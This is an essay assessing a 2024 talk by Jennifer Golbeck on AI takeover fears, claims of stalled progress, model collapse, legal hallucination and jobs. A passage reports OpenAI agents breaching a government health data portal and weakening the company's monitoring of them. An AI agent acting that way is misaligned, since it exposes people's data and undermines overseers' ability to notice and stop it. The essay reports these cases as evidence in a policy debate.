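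All this may explain why so many people have heard of AI takeover, but it can't show that takeover won't happen. Pandemics also make good films, and they do happen. *Big bang, low bar* answers a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The paper's central principle is that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Someone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely can therefore still have reason to study it. The principle doesn't settle how much study catastrophe deserves compared with, for example, a biased model that is causing people to be refused loans today.

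### Do the warnings crowd out present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

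As intended, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people, ratings of *immediate* harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings differed from the control group's. The adjusted P value is roughly the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance, corrected for the number of tests.

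| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes went against the distraction argument, although only one of the six was clearly more than chance. The seventh, a fall in perceived impact in the second study, just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third study. The unweighted average of the two impact results is a fall of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, which would be small even if it were real. People in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than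 existential ones.

This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes ordinary people care less about bias or misinformation. But it tests only part of what Golbeck, Hanna and Bender are worried about. A participant can rate every harm as more worrying at once, but a legislature has limited days for hearings, and a funder can't spend the same money on both AI takeover research and auditing loan software. Reading five headlines also can't reproduce the effect of years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible.

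Governments can sometimes work on both present harms and catastrophic risks. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the extinction statement, dealt with discrimination in housing as well as safety tests for the most powerful models. President Trump revoked the whole order in 2025. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords warned policymakers not to be distracted by exaggerated fears for human existence, but accepted that catastrophe could not be ruled out. These cases don't show how governments divided their attention, and nobody seems to have measured that well.

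### Where present harm and loss of control overlap

The distraction argument also assumes that present harms and catastrophic risks are separate subjects, which was easier to believe in 2024. By mid-October 2026, according to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. One agent breached a government health data portal. Later that month, ABC News reported that other agents had weakened the company's monitoring of them. OpenAI said the behaviour might be benign over-persistence, though it had no satisfying explanation.

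A breach of health data is a privacy harm of the kind Golbeck has warned about since 2013. It is also a small failure to control an AI system, which people who warn of catastrophe fear on a larger scale. Although the incidents don't show that a catastrophe is likely, a regulator who investigates them is working on both problems. Some of the same measures, such as outside testing and prompt reporting, would help with each.

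According to Unboxed AI's summary of the talk, Golbeck is not overly concerned about AI taking over, partly because people can always turn it off. OpenAI's cases complicate that reassurance. Nothing in them suggests that OpenAI's staff couldn't have turned the agents off, but someone first has to notice that an agent is misbehaving, which is harder if the agent has weakened the monitoring.

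## The claim that AI progress had stalled

Golbeck also doubted that AGI was near, because she thought AI was no longer improving quickly. TEDxMidAtlantic, which hosted her 2024 talk *Is AI progress stuck?*, describes ChatGPT's release in 2022 as a breakthrough but adds that "progress has slowed significantly since then", with "incremental improvements" replacing the promised exponential ones. The University of Maryland College of Information's *TEDx Talks* (2024) describes the claim in nearly the same way. Because the claim is about speed, only large and rapid improvements since 2022 would refute it.

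The claim that AI progress had stalled was more plausible in 2024 than it looks now. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and a year later the best public models were only modestly better. In *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*, Marcus challenged a popular claim that AI capabilities were doubling every 5 to 14 months. He pointed out that the study behind it had measured efficiency, or how much computing power a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance. But GPT-4 was a big advance on the first ChatGPT. OpenAI reported that scores on a simulated bar exam rose from around the bottom tenth of test-takers to around the top tenth. The slow period had therefore lasted about a year and a half at most, which is too short to establish a plateau.

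### What happened to progress

Progress did not stall. One of the clearest measures is *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which uses 240 freelance projects in fields such as animation, architecture and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer, and trained reviewers judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

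In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. On the 230 projects that the researchers keep private for testing, that is a rise from about 6 successes to about 95 in 13 months. The 2.5% score came a year after Golbeck's talk, but it could not by itself support the claim that progress had stalled, because a single low score does not show how fast scores are rising.

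Mathematics provides even stronger evidence. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The company published the proof with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little space a needle needs to turn around in, and mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only the year before.

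Golbeck does not appear to have publicly revised or repeated the plateau claim since 2024. TED Tech's re-release of the talk is the same recording, and the description of Golbeck's 2026 talk on surveillance doesn't mention the claim.

### Data and new ways of training

According to a summary of the talk on the podcast site Castbox, Golbeck argued that better models would need more reliable data, which is hard to get. This was a reasonable inference from how models had improved until then. A language model is first pretrained to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport attributes the big improvements of GPT-3 and GPT-4 to larger models and more text.

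By 2024 there were signs that text for training AI models was running short. The research group Epoch AI estimated that developers would use up the public stock of human writing between 2026 and 2032. Reuters reported that Google had agreed to pay the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year for its posts. But additional text isn't always reliable. In May 2024 Google's AI search advised people to put glue on pizza to stop the cheese sliding off, and journalists traced the advice to an old joke on Reddit.

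Golbeck also worried that AI would fill the web with poor text on which later models would be trained. This could damage those models, with rare facts disappearing first and errors accumulating. Suppose that 1% of a model's sentences about fruit mention quinces, and that the only text about fruit in its successor's training data is 100 of those sentences. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 mentions quinces, in which case the successor will have no information about them, and neither will any model trained only on the successor's output.

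In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shumailov and colleagues had shown this happening by training successive generations of a small language model, each on the output of the one before. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Adbusters' *Mad Cow AI* describes similar work at Rice University, where Richard Baraniuk and colleagues called the process a "self-consuming" loop.

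The results of these experiments depend on how much human text remains in the training data. Also in 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models did not collapse if the researchers kept the original data and added the AI-made data to it. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data every time makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulates, each generation adds less error (1, then 1/4, then 1/9 and so on), so the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first error. Developers can keep their old text and filter what they add, so contamination creates extra work and expense but does not prevent progress.

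The scarcity of human text mattered less than Golbeck expected because developers found another way to improve models. They give a model mathematics, programming and other problems whose answers a computer can check. The model makes many attempts, software marks them, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If a model solves a problem on 20% of attempts, ten independent attempts have an 89% chance of producing at least one success to learn from. This method needs problems and a way to mark the answers, but no new human-written solutions. The model learns from AI-made text, which helps here because the software has removed the failures.

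This training also taught models to reason for longer before answering, for example by trying a second method or going back to correct a mistake. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that such training had raised a model's score on a hard American school mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%. The model's answers grew longer during training, although nobody had shown it how to reason at length. OpenAI had released an early version of o1, its first model of this kind, on 12 September 2024, five days before Golbeck's university publicised the talk. The full o1 solved 74% of the problems in the same competition, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o.

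Sceptics were slow to recognise how much this mattered. When GPT-5 appeared in August 2025, a University of Edinburgh article suggested that its "deeper reasoning" mode might just be a way of making existing models work harder, since developers had already used nearly all the available data. But making models work harder can greatly improve their answers. Golbeck's premise was sound for pretraining but failed more broadly because pretraining was no longer the only source of improvement.

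Training on checkable tasks does not easily explain all the progress that followed. A program can check a proof, but it cannot reliably decide whether a client would accept an animation. Scores on the Remote Labor Index, which includes such work, rose anyway. Some of the skills that models learn on checkable problems, such as planning and noticing mistakes, probably carry over to other work.

### Hallucination

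Golbeck's argument about reliability has held up much better. According to BriefRead's summary, she said generative models hallucinate because they create text from scratch instead of retrieving it. A model picks words that are likely to come next. When it describes a famous court case, those words are usually true because the training text repeats them often. It can also produce a plausible judge and date for an obscure case, but they may be false.

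The usual remedy for hallucination is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database for relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. Legal publishers sold such tools as a cure. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three of them on 202 legal questions, which they had registered publicly in advance so that they couldn't pick questions to suit a conclusion. They graded every answer by hand, counting it as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported something. A separate grader, who had not seen the first grades, gave the same grade to 85% of a sample of answers.

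| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 45% |

All three hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a database. But Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's 17% only because it failed to answer most of the questions properly. When it did answer, it was wrong nearly half the time.

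The publishers' claims depended partly on a narrow definition of hallucination. In Stanford Legal's *AI, Liability, and Hallucinations in a Changing Tech and Law Environment* (2025), Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, explains that some marketing counted an answer as free of hallucination if the cited case existed. By that definition, Lexis+ AI did not hallucinate when it answered a question about the opinions of Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, whom lawyers had invented as a joke, by citing *Luther v. Locke*, a real case.

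More recent systems still hallucinate. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight research systems on 317 questions about EU data protection law and a national civil code. The best system, which used GPT-5, hallucinated at least one claim in 8% of its answers on civil law and 20% of those on data protection. The worst systems, built on a small open model, hallucinated in nearly half their answers on one or other body of law. The Stanford study used different questions, laws and a different definition of hallucination, so the two sets of results can't show how much legal tools improved. Oddly, a stricter count, which should include only claims that the evidence contradicts, gives the best system a higher rate on civil law, at 17%.

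Other evidence from 2026 supports the same conclusion. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) found that OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, got about a third of its references to laws and precedents wrong. Giving models the text of the relevant laws reduced the errors. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) notes that prominent law firms were still filing documents with hallucinations in April 2026. None of these tests covers the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

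A model can become very capable and still produce many flawed answers. The best system in the 2026 study made about 18 claims in an average answer on data protection, and only 1.5% of its claims were hallucinated. If hallucinations occurred at random, about 24% of such answers would contain at least one, close to the 20% that the researchers measured. One invented precedent can ruin a legal brief, but in mathematics a model can fail 99 times and still succeed on the hundredth attempt, because a proof checker can reject the failures.

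Generating text is also only part of why models hallucinate. Mirac Suzgun, another of the Stanford researchers, says models often fail to admit when they don't know an answer. In 2025 Kalai and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, argued that common tests encourage this, because they give no marks for "I don't know" and a guess might be right. Golbeck was right about the mechanism, but it doesn't hold the error rate at any particular level, because developers can change how they grade models.

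### Cost and jobs

Golbeck also questioned whether AI was worth what it cost. Investors had similar doubts in 2024. That June, *Gen AI: Too Much Spend, Too Little Benefit?*, a Goldman Sachs report, noted that companies planned to spend about $1 trillion on AI in the coming years, with little to show for it so far.

AI can now cost users much less than the value of the work it does. Anthropic charges $8 for every million tokens (words or parts of words) that Claude Fable 5.2 reads and $40 for every million it writes. If an agent reads five million tokens and writes half a million during a project (invented but plausible amounts), the attempt would cost $60. The median freelance project in the Remote Labor Index cost $200. This doesn't show that AI companies will recover what they spent on models and data centres, so that part of Golbeck's doubt is unresolved.

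She concluded that AI was unlikely to replace workers on a large scale. According to the summary on Castbox, her reason was that cheaper, open-source AI tools were available. This is a weak argument, because cheap tools make it easier for employers to replace staff, even if they make it harder for AI companies to earn money.

Unreliability is a better reason to expect replacement to be slow. Suppose the $60 attempt also needs $40 of someone's time to check, and the client hires a freelancer for $200 whenever it fails. Trying the AI first then costs $295 on average at a success rate of 2.5%, and $217 at 41.3%. It is cheaper than going straight to the freelancer only if the success rate is above 50%. Capability can therefore rise for years with little effect on jobs and then have a large effect quite suddenly. Somebody also has to do the checking, and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan,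 in Fortune, expects AI to create more of that work.

The employment figures so far are hard to interpret. An article in Fortune (2026) argued that by 2025 language models had taken over many jobs in only a few cases, and that companies had wrongly blamed AI for some layoffs. *What is really happening to jobs?*, from the Stanford economics institute SIEPR, concludes that the overall effect is probably small, though AI may partly explain why new graduates struggle to find work.

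In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported that the number of white-collar jobs in the United States was 1.5 million below its pre-pandemic trend. According to Axios, white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from people employers never hired, and the researchers named AI as a possible cause.

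The report does not prove that AI caused the fall. The 1.5 million is the gap between the actual figure and a projection, so it depends on whether the old trend would have continued. The fall began only a month after GPT-4's release, when hardly any employer could have replaced its staff with AI. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom could explain at least part of it.

A better test compares similar workers whose jobs differ in how much of the work AI can do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did this in 2025 with American payroll records. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed, even after the researchers allowed for changes affecting whole firms. This is evidence of some effect on young workers, but one much smaller than mass replacement. Golbeck's forecast has held so far, although the rapid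 progress she didn't expect makes it less likely to keep holding.

### Human intelligence and productivity

Golbeck ended the talk by arguing that human intelligence is more than productivity. According to BriefRead's summary, she said that AI can imitate emotional connection, creativity and empathy but can't truly replicate them, and that this should ease fears of AGI taking over. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a system could gain power over people without feeling anything for them. The claim about creativity also looks weaker after the proof of the local smoothing conjecture, unless creativity requires inner experience as well as new ideas.

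Her point about human worth is much stronger, because it doesn't depend on what AI can do. Nobody's value as a friend or parent falls when a model gets a better score. Who does something can matter as much as how well they do it. On Stanford Legal, Ho recalls a judge in veterans' cases who regularly met people who expected to lose and only wanted someone to hear them. A more accurate decision from a machine would not have given them that. In a 2024 experiment, Yin, Jia and Wakslak found that AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but people felt less heard once they learned a message came from AI.
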